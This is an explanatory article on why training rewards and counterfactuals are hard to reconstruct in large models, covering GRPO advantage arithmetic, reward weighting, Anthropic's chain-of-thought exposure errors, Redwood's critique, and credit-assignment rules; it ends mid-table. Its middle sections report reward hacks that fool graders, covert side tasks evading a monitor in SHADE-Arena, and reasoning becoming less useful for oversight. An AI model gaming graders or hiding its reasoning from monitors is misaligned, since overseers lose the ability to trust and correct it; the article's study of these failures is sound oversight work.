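# Why reconstructing training rewards and counterfactuals gets harder as machine-learning systems grow more complicated

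## What training rewards and counterfactuals are, and why anyone reconstructs them

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by adjusting them in response to feedback, instead of writing their rules by hand. The feedback mostly takes two forms. A *label* is an answer or judgement that someone attaches to a training example, such as marking an email as urgent, and the program learns to match it. A *reward* is a number that scores something the program did, and training uses it to make similar behaviour more or less likely. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Engineers have used it to teach programs to play Go and simulated figures to walk and, more recently, to improve the language models that write software.

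Reconstructing training rewards means working out afterwards what the training feedback rewarded overall. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened if something specific had been different, for example that the model would have refused if the reviewers had been stricter. Both take almost no work to figure out in a small program, but in a large one the answers take much more work or become ambiguous, and some can't be found at all. What is lost in a large program is easiest to see by looking at a small one.

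### A program that sorts email

Suppose the owner of a mailbox labels 1,000 old emails "urgent" or "can wait" and saves the labels in a log. A very simple learning program trains on them only by counting how many times each sender's mail got each label, and it keeps the counts in a table with one row per sender. It then files new mail under whichever label that sender's mail has had more often.

The landlord sent 40 of the emails, and the owner marked 25 of them as urgent and 15 as able to wait. A program that files the landlord's mail as urgent therefore matches 25 labels, and one that lets it wait matches 15, so the incentive to file it as urgent is ten labels. The same subtraction on every other row gives the rest of the log's incentives, and the log contains no others.

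Suppose ten of those 25 urgent emails had carried the other label. We can test this by changing ten entries in a copy of the log and running the count again. The row becomes 15 urgent to 25 not urgent, so the retrained program no longer marks the landlord's emails as urgent. The experiment takes seconds and gives an exact answer.

A less crude sorter would give every word a weight and adjust the weights to fit the labels. Its rows would no longer be separate, since a label on the landlord's email would also change the weight of "Tuesday" and so affect how other people's mail is sorted. But the log would still contain everything used in training, and retraining on 1,000 emails would still take seconds.

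The program can also learn by reward. Say it now has three folders, "urgent", "can wait" and "junk". It puts each email in one, and the owner presses thumbs up (a reward of 1) or thumbs down (0). The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its next action or word. This program's policy is a table, while large systems use a neural network. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt or starting state to the end. Here, an episode is the handling of one email. A *rollout* is the recorded output of one episode during training. The *grader* is whatever produces the reward, in this case the owner.

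A log of rewards contains less information than a log of labels because it covers only the answers the program gave. If the label is "urgent", we know that "urgent" would have scored 1 and any other answer 0. But if the program chose "junk" and got a thumbs down, we can't tell which of the other two folders would have earned a thumbs up.

### Four questions

Someone who asks what a system "was trained to do" may mean any of the following.

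1. **The record.** What did the graders reward?
2. **The total incentive.** What did the rewards add up to? That is, for any behaviour the system might have adopted, how strongly did the whole body of feedback favour it over the alternatives?
3. **The cause.** Which labels or rewards produced this particular behaviour?
4. **The counterfactual.** What would the system do, or earn, in circumstances that did not occur?

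With the table of senders, one file answers all four, which makes it tempting to treat them as one question. They come apart quickly.

A standard trick of reward design already separates the record from the total incentive. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describe reward shaping, in which designers pay out small extra rewards for progress. In the best-known version the reward for a step from state s to state s′ becomes R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here R is the original reward, Φ is a score for how promising a state looks, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. One of their examples is a maze in which Φ is minus the distance to the exit. Set γ to 1 and start the program six squares away. Each step closer pays an extra +1 and each step back an extra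 −1, so every route that reaches the exit collects exactly six in hints, however much it wanders. A person skimming the log would see a great many rewards for heading towards the exit and might think that the hints favoured the direct route. Summed over the episode, they favour no successful route over another. (They can still speed up learning, so they may well matter to the cause of what a half-trained system does.)

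Even in the mailbox example, it is hard to say which label caused the program to file the landlord's mail as urgent. The 25 urgent labels produced that result together, and no single one was necessary. Deleting any one of them leaves a count of 24 to 15, which gives the same result. Eleven would have to be deleted to change it.

Working out the counterfactual also requires more than the total incentive. Two sorters might agree on all 1,000 logged emails, one going by the sender and the other by the words, and then disagree on the next email because the landlord has written from a new address. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks in general can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in quite different ways, and so behave differently on other data.

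Training may not even settle on the solution that best fits the feedback. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw here on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics due to Sumio Watanabe. Its approximate score for a solution, where lower is better, is n·ℓ + λ·log n, with n the number of examples, ℓ the average error per example and λ a measure of the solution's complexity. Suppose a crude rule's average error is 0.01 higher than an exact rule's, but its λ is lower by 10. At 1,000 examples, the crude rule's extra error adds 10 to its score and its lower complexity takes off 69, so it scores better than the exact rule. At 10,000 examples, the extra error adds 100 and the lower complexity takes off only 92, so the exact rule scores better. The worry is that the crude rule could be the one nobody wanted. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and it is a hypothesis that ordinary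 training behaves the same way.

The fourth heading covers two kinds of counterfactual, which take very different amounts of work to test. The first changes the situation, as in "What if the landlord wrote from a new address?", and anyone with a copy of the program can try it. The second changes the training history, as in "What if ten labels had been different?", and someone has to train the program again to test it. Working out what reward the system would earn also requires a grader who can score the new behaviour.

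A fifth question is what the designer wanted. The other four do not answer it, and someone with a perfect record could still have to infer it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who choose a reward with certain training scenarios in mind, then see the system meet a type of terrain they never considered. The reward still assigns a number there, but the number may have little to do with what anyone wanted. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the designer's aim, interpreted in light of the scenarios the designer had in mind.

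### Who wants the answers

Trainers mostly need to know the total incentive, and they need to know it before the next run. If a model's answers keep getting longer, they want to know which grader is rewarding longer answers and how strongly.

Auditors, whether regulators or a company's own safety staff, have to start with the developer's records. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes documents, for designers and regulators, that describe a system's rewards. It also gives a reason why a single document might become outdated. Designers adjust the reward, watch how the behaviour changes, and adjust again, often because they can measure only a stand-in for what they want. For example, a self-driving car's designers have no perfect definition of good driving, so they reward the absence of accidents. A report on the first version of that reward could be a poor guide to a system trained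 on the fifth version.

Someone investigating a fault wants to know its cause and usually also a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without that cause. For example, if a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins, as happened in one real case, an engineer will want to know which rewards encouraged the habit and whether it would have appeared without them.

### How a large language model gets its rewards

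In 2026, the training of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Each actual next fragment serves as a label, so there are trillions of labels, compared with the mailbox owner's 1,000, and no person chose them one by one.

The next stage of training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example outputs, such as good answers to questions. Then the developer trains the model by reward. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, graders score them, and training compares the scores. Suppose four attempts at a programming problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an *advantage* (its margin over the comparison set) of 0.75, and each of the others has an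 advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the rest less so. If all four attempts had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero, and the first attempt's score of 1 would have had no effect on the model. Developers often add a penalty for diverging from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was when reward training began.

The reward affects the model only through these adjustments. The model does not have to receive the reward as an input, which is one reason to be careful with the common claim that a model "wants" reward.

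Graders include test programs that check whether code runs, people who compare two answers, and other language models that mark answers against written guidelines. Another grader is the *reward model*, a network that developers train on human or AI judgements to predict the score an output would get. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that reward models are practical because training by reward takes too many episodes for a user to give feedback on all of them. They add that putting the objective and the behaviour in separate networks makes the system clearer, since anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for.

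That holds only as far as someone understands the reward function. A reward model is trained on labels, and even if all those labels are on file, how the model would score an unfamiliar answer is still a counterfactual question about a neural network. Anyone who wants to know which kinds of answer a reward model scores highly first has to ask the four questions about the reward model itself.

In the last step, developers collect outputs from a finished model, often the ones that scored well, and use them as training examples for its successor. A grader's reward for the old model's output can therefore help determine the new model's training labels, but the new model's reward log will not record that reward.

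### What makes the questions harder

Dewey (2014) described this trend early, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, arguing that reward design becomes more important and more difficult as reward-trained systems become more general and autonomous. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, similarly expected accidents to matter more as agents grew more complex and acted with less supervision. A decade after Dewey's paper, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated Dewey's point about rewards almost as common knowledge.

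Dewey's principle is about designing rewards, not reconstructing them afterwards. The two problems are related but distinct, since engineers can log a badly designed reward perfectly. But a person who could not have foreseen what a reward would produce will often struggle to say later what produced the behaviour. Several changes since programs were small have made both tasks harder.

The most visible complication is the number of reward sources. Even the simulated walker used as an example in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a reward with three parts, for staying up, moving forward and not wasting effort. The weights given to such parts matter a great deal, and people tend to find them by trial and error. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests an agent with one main task and up to three side constraints, such as staying out of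 lava and not running out of energy. It tries seven weights for each constraint, which makes 343 combinations when there are three. A log that accurately listed the scores but omitted the weights would not be enough to work out the total incentive. For models that write code, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists unstable aggregation, or problems in combining separate scores, among the common failures, and asks developers to report their reward designs explicitly.

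Training in stages also makes counterfactuals harder to reconstruct. Reward training mostly strengthens behaviors the model already shows occasionally, so the effect of a reward depends on what the model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning. The same reward log applied to a different starting model would give a different result. To test a change to an early stage, an experimenter has to rerun every later stage.

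It can also be hard to tell which part of a system earned the score. A present-day system may consist of several copies of a model that pass work to one another, along with search tools and a store of notes, and their joint product gets one grade. Episodes have grown longer too. The sorter made one decision per reward, whereas a coding agent may take thousands of steps before a test passes or fails. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* describes a car that gets its reward only at the end of a whole trip, with no signal for good turns along the way. The problem of dividing responsibility for one outcome among the steps or components that produced it is called *credit assignment*, and a log with a single number at the end is not enough to solve it.

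Counterfactuals have become harder to reconstruct mainly because training data now depend on the system's own behaviour. When the mailbox owner changed ten labels, the other 990 stayed the same. But changing ten rewards early in reward training shifts the policy a little, which changes its next rollouts and therefore the outputs that graders score, and those scores shift the policy again. Eventually the old log contains episodes that would never have happened with the changed rewards, so editing the log and retraining on it wouldn't show the effect of those changes. Finding that out requires new rollouts and new grading, but the graders may have changed their standards or left. Developers can gather some of the missing evidence in advance, for instance through *counterfactual oversight*, which means labelling a random, unpredictable share of a system's decisions after it has made them and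 training on those labels.

Finally, a system may come to model its graders. The sorter had no representation of its owner, but a language model has learned from text that includes descriptions of how companies train and test language models, and its behaviour may come to depend on what it predicts a grader will reward. This is called *reward-seeking*. It undermines even counterfactuals that can be tested without retraining. When an experimenter runs the system in a new situation to see what it does, that situation may look like a test, and the result may not carry over to one that does not.

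## Adding up rewards from many sources

A model that writes code may get scores from a test program, a reward model and another language model that checks style. Training needs one number per attempt, so developers combine the scores, usually in a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one grader's score and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Training processes this sum further before changing the model, which alters the effect of each weight, so the scores and weights alone are not enough to work out the total incentive.

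### From a sum to a change in the model

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Within a group of attempts at one prompt, it computes each attempt's advantage as

A = (r − mean) / std,

where r is the attempt's total score, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the group. *SAW* (2026), a paper on reweighting rewards during training, gives this formula for a summed reward. The example of four attempts in the previous section stopped at the subtraction. The division puts prompts with widely and narrowly spread scores on the same scale, and it turns out to do the most damage to the weights.

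Training then limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model, a step called clipping. For each word in an attempt (strictly, each fragment of text), it divides the word's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Once that ratio passes a limit, often 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the word's probability, though the high score stays in the log. The objective in *SAW* also averages over the words in each attempt, so if two wrong answers both score zero, each word in a 1,000-word answer is pushed down a tenth as hard as each word in a 100-word one.

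The penalty for straying from the reference model also changes the incentive. Training usually maximises R − β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the current model gives to an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the best policy for this objective, the odds of an answer over a rival that scored 0.3 lower would be e^(0.3/β) times what they were in the reference model. The same difference in scores would therefore multiply the odds by about 20 when β is 0.1, but by about 4.5 when β is 0.2.

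Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, found signs that the penalty can shape something no grader was meant to score. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and news stories, and measured how much the emotional tone varied. The variance was 0.210 before reward training. Afterwards it was 0.184 with β at 0.05, 0.121 at 0.1 and 0.073 at 0.2. With β at 0.1, loosening the penalty on emotional words alone raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158. So the penalty seems to have flattened the tone, which is odd, because a stronger pull towards the original model should have kept the tone closer to the original's. The paper also attributes about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty. But in its table the positive and negative shares for each term add up to 1, which fits a different reading better, that 82% of the penalty's own effect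 on those words was suppressive.

A single grader can also add up several scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives and changes their weights according to the prompt, so no single list of weights describes it.

### How much a ten per cent bonus counts

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good style earns a bonus of 0.1. Going by these weights, correctness appears to matter ten times as much as style. Here is how GRPO handles these rewards in four groups of four attempts.

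| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, none with the style | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.433 | 1.73 |
| All correct, one with the style | 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0433 | 1.73 |
| All wrong, one with the style | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0433 | 1.73 |
| Two correct, one of them with the style | 1.1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.526 | 1.09 |

When only one attempt is correct, the average is 0.25, so that attempt is 0.75 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives an advantage of 1.73. When all four are correct, the average is 1.025 and the stylish attempt is 0.075 above it, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, at 0.0433, so the advantage is again 1.73. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with three in the denominator instead of four, which makes both advantages 1.5.) So the "ten per cent" bonus has as much effect as correctness would whenever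 correctness doesn't vary within the group. Even if every answer is wrong, training pushes towards the stylish one as hard as it would push towards the only right one.

When correctness varies, the bonus has little effect. In the group with two correct attempts, the stylish one gets 1.09 and the plain one gets 0.90, a difference of 0.19. In the all-correct group, the same bonus makes a difference of 2.31, about twelve times as much. In general, the difference is 0.1 divided by the group's standard deviation.

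The balance also shifts as the model improves. If its attempts are independent and it solves a problem half the time, all four are correct in about 6% of groups. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, all four are correct in 81% of groups, and only style distinguishes the attempts in those groups. Style therefore has more influence as the model improves, even though its logged weight stays at 0.1 throughout. *SAW* reports a similar pattern in a run that trained a model to use software tools with equally weighted rewards. The correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. That fits the arithmetic, though format might also simply take longer to learn.

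Leaving out the division would restore the ratio, since the advantages would be 0.75 for correctness and 0.075 for style. Developers who keep the division can still work out the effective incentive, but they need every grader's score for every attempt in every group, not just the total scores.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding scores before normalising them also hides which graders an attempt satisfied. Suppose accuracy and politeness each earn 1. A rude, accurate answer and a polite, inaccurate one both total 1, so they get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that once training has summed the rewards, it can't distinguish combinations with equal totals. Different totals can also produce the same advantages. A group that scores 2, 0, 0, 0 gets the same advantages as one that scores 1, 0, 0, 0, so satisfying both graders counts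 for no more than satisfying one.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that conflicting rewards cause further trouble. Suppose four answers get 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 for detail, and 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.52 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1.02. The graders disagreed strongly about the first and third answers, but this cancels out in the totals. The last answer gets an advantage of 1.73 for a margin of 0.02, which could be noise.

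*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group, summing the results, and then rescaling the sums across the whole batch of prompts. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses this method to train a search agent and applies the weights after the separate normalisation. In the style example, weighting after normalisation restores the ten-to-one ratio, because the stylish attempt gets 0.173 when all four attempts are correct and the only correct attempt gets 1.73 when one is.

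The final rescaling can undo this. If every group in the batch had four correct attempts and one with the style, the sums would have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the batch, and dividing by it would turn 0.173 into 1.73 again. A batch with more variation in correctness would leave the bonus smaller. The value of the bonus now depends on the other prompts in the batch, whereas under GRPO it depended on the other attempts in the group. Separate normalisation also ignores how large a difference the grader found, because it stretches a group whose marks run from 0.50 to 0.51 as far as one whose marks run from 0 to 1. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the method a form of implicit reward weighting, which seems right. The method gives better control of the weights, but the configuration file doesn't show the effective weights.

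### When the record itself is wrong

So far, the log has been accurate but hard to add up. A large developer can't assume its log is accurate. It trains on many *environments*, each a set of tasks packaged with the tools and graders they need, and different teams may build them. If someone replaces a reward model halfway through a run, a quality score of 0.7 means something different after the change. Nobody can notice this from the log unless it records which version of the reward model produced each score.

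Some wrong scores look correct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the monitoring that Anthropic runs during reward training. The monitoring caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, which are tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly. One hack it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it, which a reward log would show as a correct answer.

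The weights in use may also differ from those the developer intended. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later report by Anthropic, quotes the company's account of a mistake in training Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared conversations that already contained bad behaviour, to teach the model to report it. A bug gave weight 1 to all the model's turns, including the bad behaviour, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to report it. Anthropic noticed and restarted training from a point before the mistake. An accurate summary of the data's purpose would not have shown what the model learned from it.

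### The exposed reasoning at Anthropic

Developers can also be mistaken about what a grader has access to. Current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people and monitoring programs read it for signs that a model intends to cheat. If a grader also reads it and lowers the score for alarming passages, training may teach the model to leave out those passages but keep the behaviour. Anthropic's policy was to avoid this. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, clarifying that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought.

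Four months later, the *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reward-training episodes. The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained earlier.

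Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, put the share for that model at roughly 0.1%. Mowshowitz quotes new estimates for several models that Anthropic published in August.

| Model | Share of episodes first reported | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | affected, no share given | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
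| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

Some shares fell, and one nearly tripled. The August figures cover leaked episodes "that were trained on", so a narrower definition may explain part of the drop. Mowshowitz describes the figures as lower bounds. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had found more leaks after thinking almost all of them were gone.

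After the April disclosure, the AI safety group Redwood Research criticized Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked them after an earlier, separate error exposed reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood guessed that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not depend much on reading the reasoning, but Redwood's main worry was that a company that can't tell what its graders receive may make the same kind of mistake when a future safety case depends on it more.

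### Did the exposure change anything?

Readers of the forum copy of Redwood's post disagreed about whether the error was harmful. One argued that it was sloppy but harmless, because in office work or computer use the grader only has to check whether the model finished the task, which the reasoning doesn't affect. Another replied that a reward model's instructions may well cover conduct too. Even a grader that checks only for completed tasks might give a lower score to an attempt if its reasoning includes a plan to cheat.

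Anthropic's account supports the reply for at least some episodes. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, some of the graders that received the reasoning were preference models (a type of reward model), which would have put some training pressure on the reasoning. The report does not break down the 8% by type of grader. Exposing the reasoning would have had no effect where the reward code only checked a cell in the finished spreadsheet.

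The behavioural evidence is hard to interpret. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain some or all of the increase. Mowshowitz reports that by August Anthropic thought the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

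A forum commenter compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8. The share of exposed episodes had fallen from 7.8% to 0.1%, but the success rate on SHADE-Arena hadn't changed significantly, which suggested that exposure had little effect. On the August estimates, however, the share fell only from 1.4% to 0.27%, so any effect would have been harder to detect. The commenter also noted that Opus 4.8 had less control over its reasoning than any Anthropic model in a while, as you would expect if exposure teaches control. Because the two models differ in many other ways, comparing them can't settle whether exposure has an effect.

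Redwood's post includes a guess that Anthropic's training does lead its models to put less of their thinking into the reasoning text than OpenAI's models do, but that these accidents are not the main cause. On this view, the models don't separate thinking sharply from output, so rewards for the output shape the thinking anyway. Counting exposure model by model can also miss inherited habits, because Anthropic uses transcripts from older models in the early training of new ones. A habit that exposure taught an older model could pass to a successor whose own share is close to zero. A later section covers the methods needed to trace a behaviour to particular rewards.

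### Checking what a grader responds to

Redwood suggests two checks, and neither requires retraining the model. One is to take recorded attempts, change only the reasoning, and run the grader again. If the score changes, the grader responds to the reasoning, regardless of how it is documented. A grader that is itself a language model may give slightly different scores to identical input, so the experimenter has to measure that variation too. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the changed reasoning lowers the score by 0.02 on average, a single comparison can't reliably detect the drop, but about 450 pairs will make the average drop three times its standard error.

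A grader might ignore a paraphrase of the reasoning but still deduct marks for an admission of cheating, so a null result applies only to the kinds of change tested. A commenter on the forum recommended running automatic tests before each training run. Such a test could put a unique string in the reasoning and raise an alarm if the string appeared in the grader's input. This would detect that the grader had access to the reasoning even if it didn't use it.

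Changing an input and rerunning the grader is also a safer way to measure that input's influence than inferring it from inside the network. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models exactly into contributions from different parts of each network, then swapped those parts between a preferred answer and a rejected one to see how the score changed. The rank correlation between the contributions and the effects of the swaps, which would be 1 if both ranked the parts in the same order, averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

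The other check is to read a random sample of exactly what the graders received. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, a sample of n will include at least one faulty episode with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
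| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

As Redwood says, a reader who knew that reasoning was not supposed to be there would almost certainly have found the fault in Mythos Preview's training in an afternoon. Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

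Reading episodes at random is nearly useless for finding the fault that affects 0.01% of them. Sampling where a fault would do the most harm helps. If all the affected episodes fell in the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and a random sample of 100 of those would include at least one affected episode 63% of the time.

An effect too small for these checks to detect can still matter. Suppose a grader deducts 0.02 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, while scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nobody would notice the deduction in a single episode. Over a million such episodes, the deductions add up to 20,000, while the random variation mostly cancels and typically leaves a total of around 500. Training adds up many small updates in a similar way, so a slight but consistent bias can outweigh much larger noise.

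Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make the bias even larger. Suppose four attempts are all correct, but one loses 0.02 for being frank about a shortcut. The scores are 0.98, 1, 1 and 1, and the frank attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 because that small deduction is the only difference in reward within the group.

### Reward Reports and present disclosure

Most outsiders can't run any of these checks, so they depend on what developers write down. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) develops in detail a proposal made a year earlier in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. In its template, designers state what the system optimises, why they chose that objective, what they expect the system to do and what evidence would show that their assumptions are wrong. They then update the document as the system and its feedback change. The paper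 includes a full example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, and shorter ones for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

Gilbert and colleagues contrast this with model cards, which describe a model's properties at one point in time, and with impact assessments that a public body carries out before it buys a system. A series of model cards would show that a chatbot had changed between versions, but not that the designers had altered the reward, or why.

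A Reward Report would help with some of these problems, since it could list the graders, their versions and weights, and the date of each change. It would not give the effective weights unless designers added statistics from the groups, such as how often correctness varied. It also might not have revealed the exposed reasoning, because Anthropic would presumably have written, in good faith, that its graders didn't receive any. The question about evidence against the designers' assumptions might have helped more, if someone had answered it by proposing to read 100 grader inputs.

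Anthropic now publishes more informative accounts of accidents than of ordinary rewards. The *Alignment Risk Update* gives the share of episodes affected, the task areas and the earlier models involved, which made Redwood's criticism possible. The system card's summary of Opus 4.8's training covers everything after pretraining in one sentence that doesn't mention graders or weights. Even knowing the share of exposed episodes, an outsider can't tell how strong the incentive was, because that depends on how often the reasoning changed a score and how much else varied in the same group.

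Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to monitor them, and that some will stay paused until someone has reviewed them by hand. A news item on Webull gives the target for leaks of reasoning as less than 0.1% of episodes. To confirm that figure with 95% confidence by reading grader inputs, an auditor would need about 3,000 random samples with no leaks.

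## Dividing one reward among many parts and steps

Even a complete and accurate reward log usually has only one total per attempt, and an attempt can be very long. Zhang's survey of how training divides up such totals, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), cites a setup for fixing software bugs in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes). Systems of several *agents*, usually copies of a model that each have their own instructions and choose their own actions, can run longer still. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives a figure of up to 1,500 coordinated steps for one such system, Kimi's Agent Swarm.

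GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore causes dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty. Giving each step the credit it deserves is harder, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if that step had been missing or different. Several rules exist for making this comparison, and they give different answers even for systems with two or three parts.

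### Taking one part away

The simplest rule removes one part and measures how far the score drops:

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

Here G is the score of the whole system, and D_i is the *difference reward* of part i. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA from the late 1990s. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), they apply it to the routers that send data across a network. They call their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

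Suppose two routers each have one packet to send. They share a link whose total cost is x³ when x packets use it, and each also has a private link with a cost of 2. A router alone on the shared link would have a cost of 1, so both choose it, and the total cost is 8. If one of them moved to its private link, the total would be 3. Let G be minus the total cost. A router's difference reward is G minus the value G would have without that router's packet, which is −1 here. On the crowded link, the reward is −8 − (−1) = −7, and moving to the private link would change it to −3 − (−1) = −2. The router's own share of the cost on the crowded link is only 4, which understates the harm because its packet also raises the other packet's cost. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, packets cost up to 32% more under shortest-path routing than under algorithms built on their theory.

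Part i cannot affect the second term, so any change in its behaviour that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes noise. If 100 agents each add a random +1 or −1 to the score, the total has a standard deviation of 10, which makes any one agent's contribution hard to detect. Subtracting the other 99 contributions leaves only that agent's own. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early statement of the theory, treats these two properties as requirements for a good private reward.

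But difference rewards can fail badly as a way of dividing up a score. Suppose two checkers read a document that contains an error, the system scores 1 if at least one of them catches it, and both do. Without the first checker the score would still be 1, so its difference reward is 0. The same is true of the second, so the two rewards add up to 0 even though the checkers together earned a score of 1.

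When every part is necessary, the difference rewards can add up to more than the system's score. Suppose one agent finds a bug, another writes the fix and a third installs it, and the system scores 1 only if all three succeed. Removing any one agent reduces the score to 0, so each has a difference reward of 1, and the three rewards add up to 3.

### Averaging over what an agent might have done

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA that compares an agent's action with what the same agent might have done instead. Its advantage for agent a is

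A_a = Q(s, u) − Σ_u′ π_a(u′) · Q(s, (u_−a, u′)).

Q is the output of a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the reward that follows when the agents take the joint action u in situation s. The sum is the critic's average prediction over agent a's possible actions u′, each weighted by the probability π_a(u′) that the agent would have chosen it. The other agents' actions, u_−a, stay as they were. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting this average does not bias training because the average doesn't depend on the action the agent actually took.

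If each checker does its check half the time and both did so this time, the first one's advantage is 1 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0, the same as its difference reward. If the second checker had skipped its check, the first one's advantage would be 1 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.5. So COMA does reward checking over many attempts, as long as the other checker sometimes skips its check.

The advantage also shrinks as an agent becomes more reliable. In the bug-fixing system, an agent that succeeds half the time gets an advantage of 0.5 when all three succeed, but one that succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.01. An investigator who finds an advantage near zero would therefore need to know whether the agent is useless or nearly always does something essential.

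Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In all four scenarios, its win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a version that used an ordinary average in place of the counterfactual one. In the scenario with the most varied army, it won 47% of battles, while a simple hand-written rule won 63%. They used a critic because StarCraft, like the real world, can't be reset to an exact earlier state and played again. The credit therefore depends on the critic's estimates for actions the agents didn't take.

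### Shapley values

A third rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each part raises the score when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average over all the orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ G(S with i) − G(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other parts, where n is the total number of parts and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before part i.

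Whichever checker is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other doesn't change it. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½. In the bug-fixing system, only the last agent added raises the score, and each agent is last in a third of the orders, so each gets ⅓. Shapley values always add up to the full system's score minus the score with no parts.

| Rule | Two checkers, either is enough | Three agents, all necessary |
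|---|---|---|
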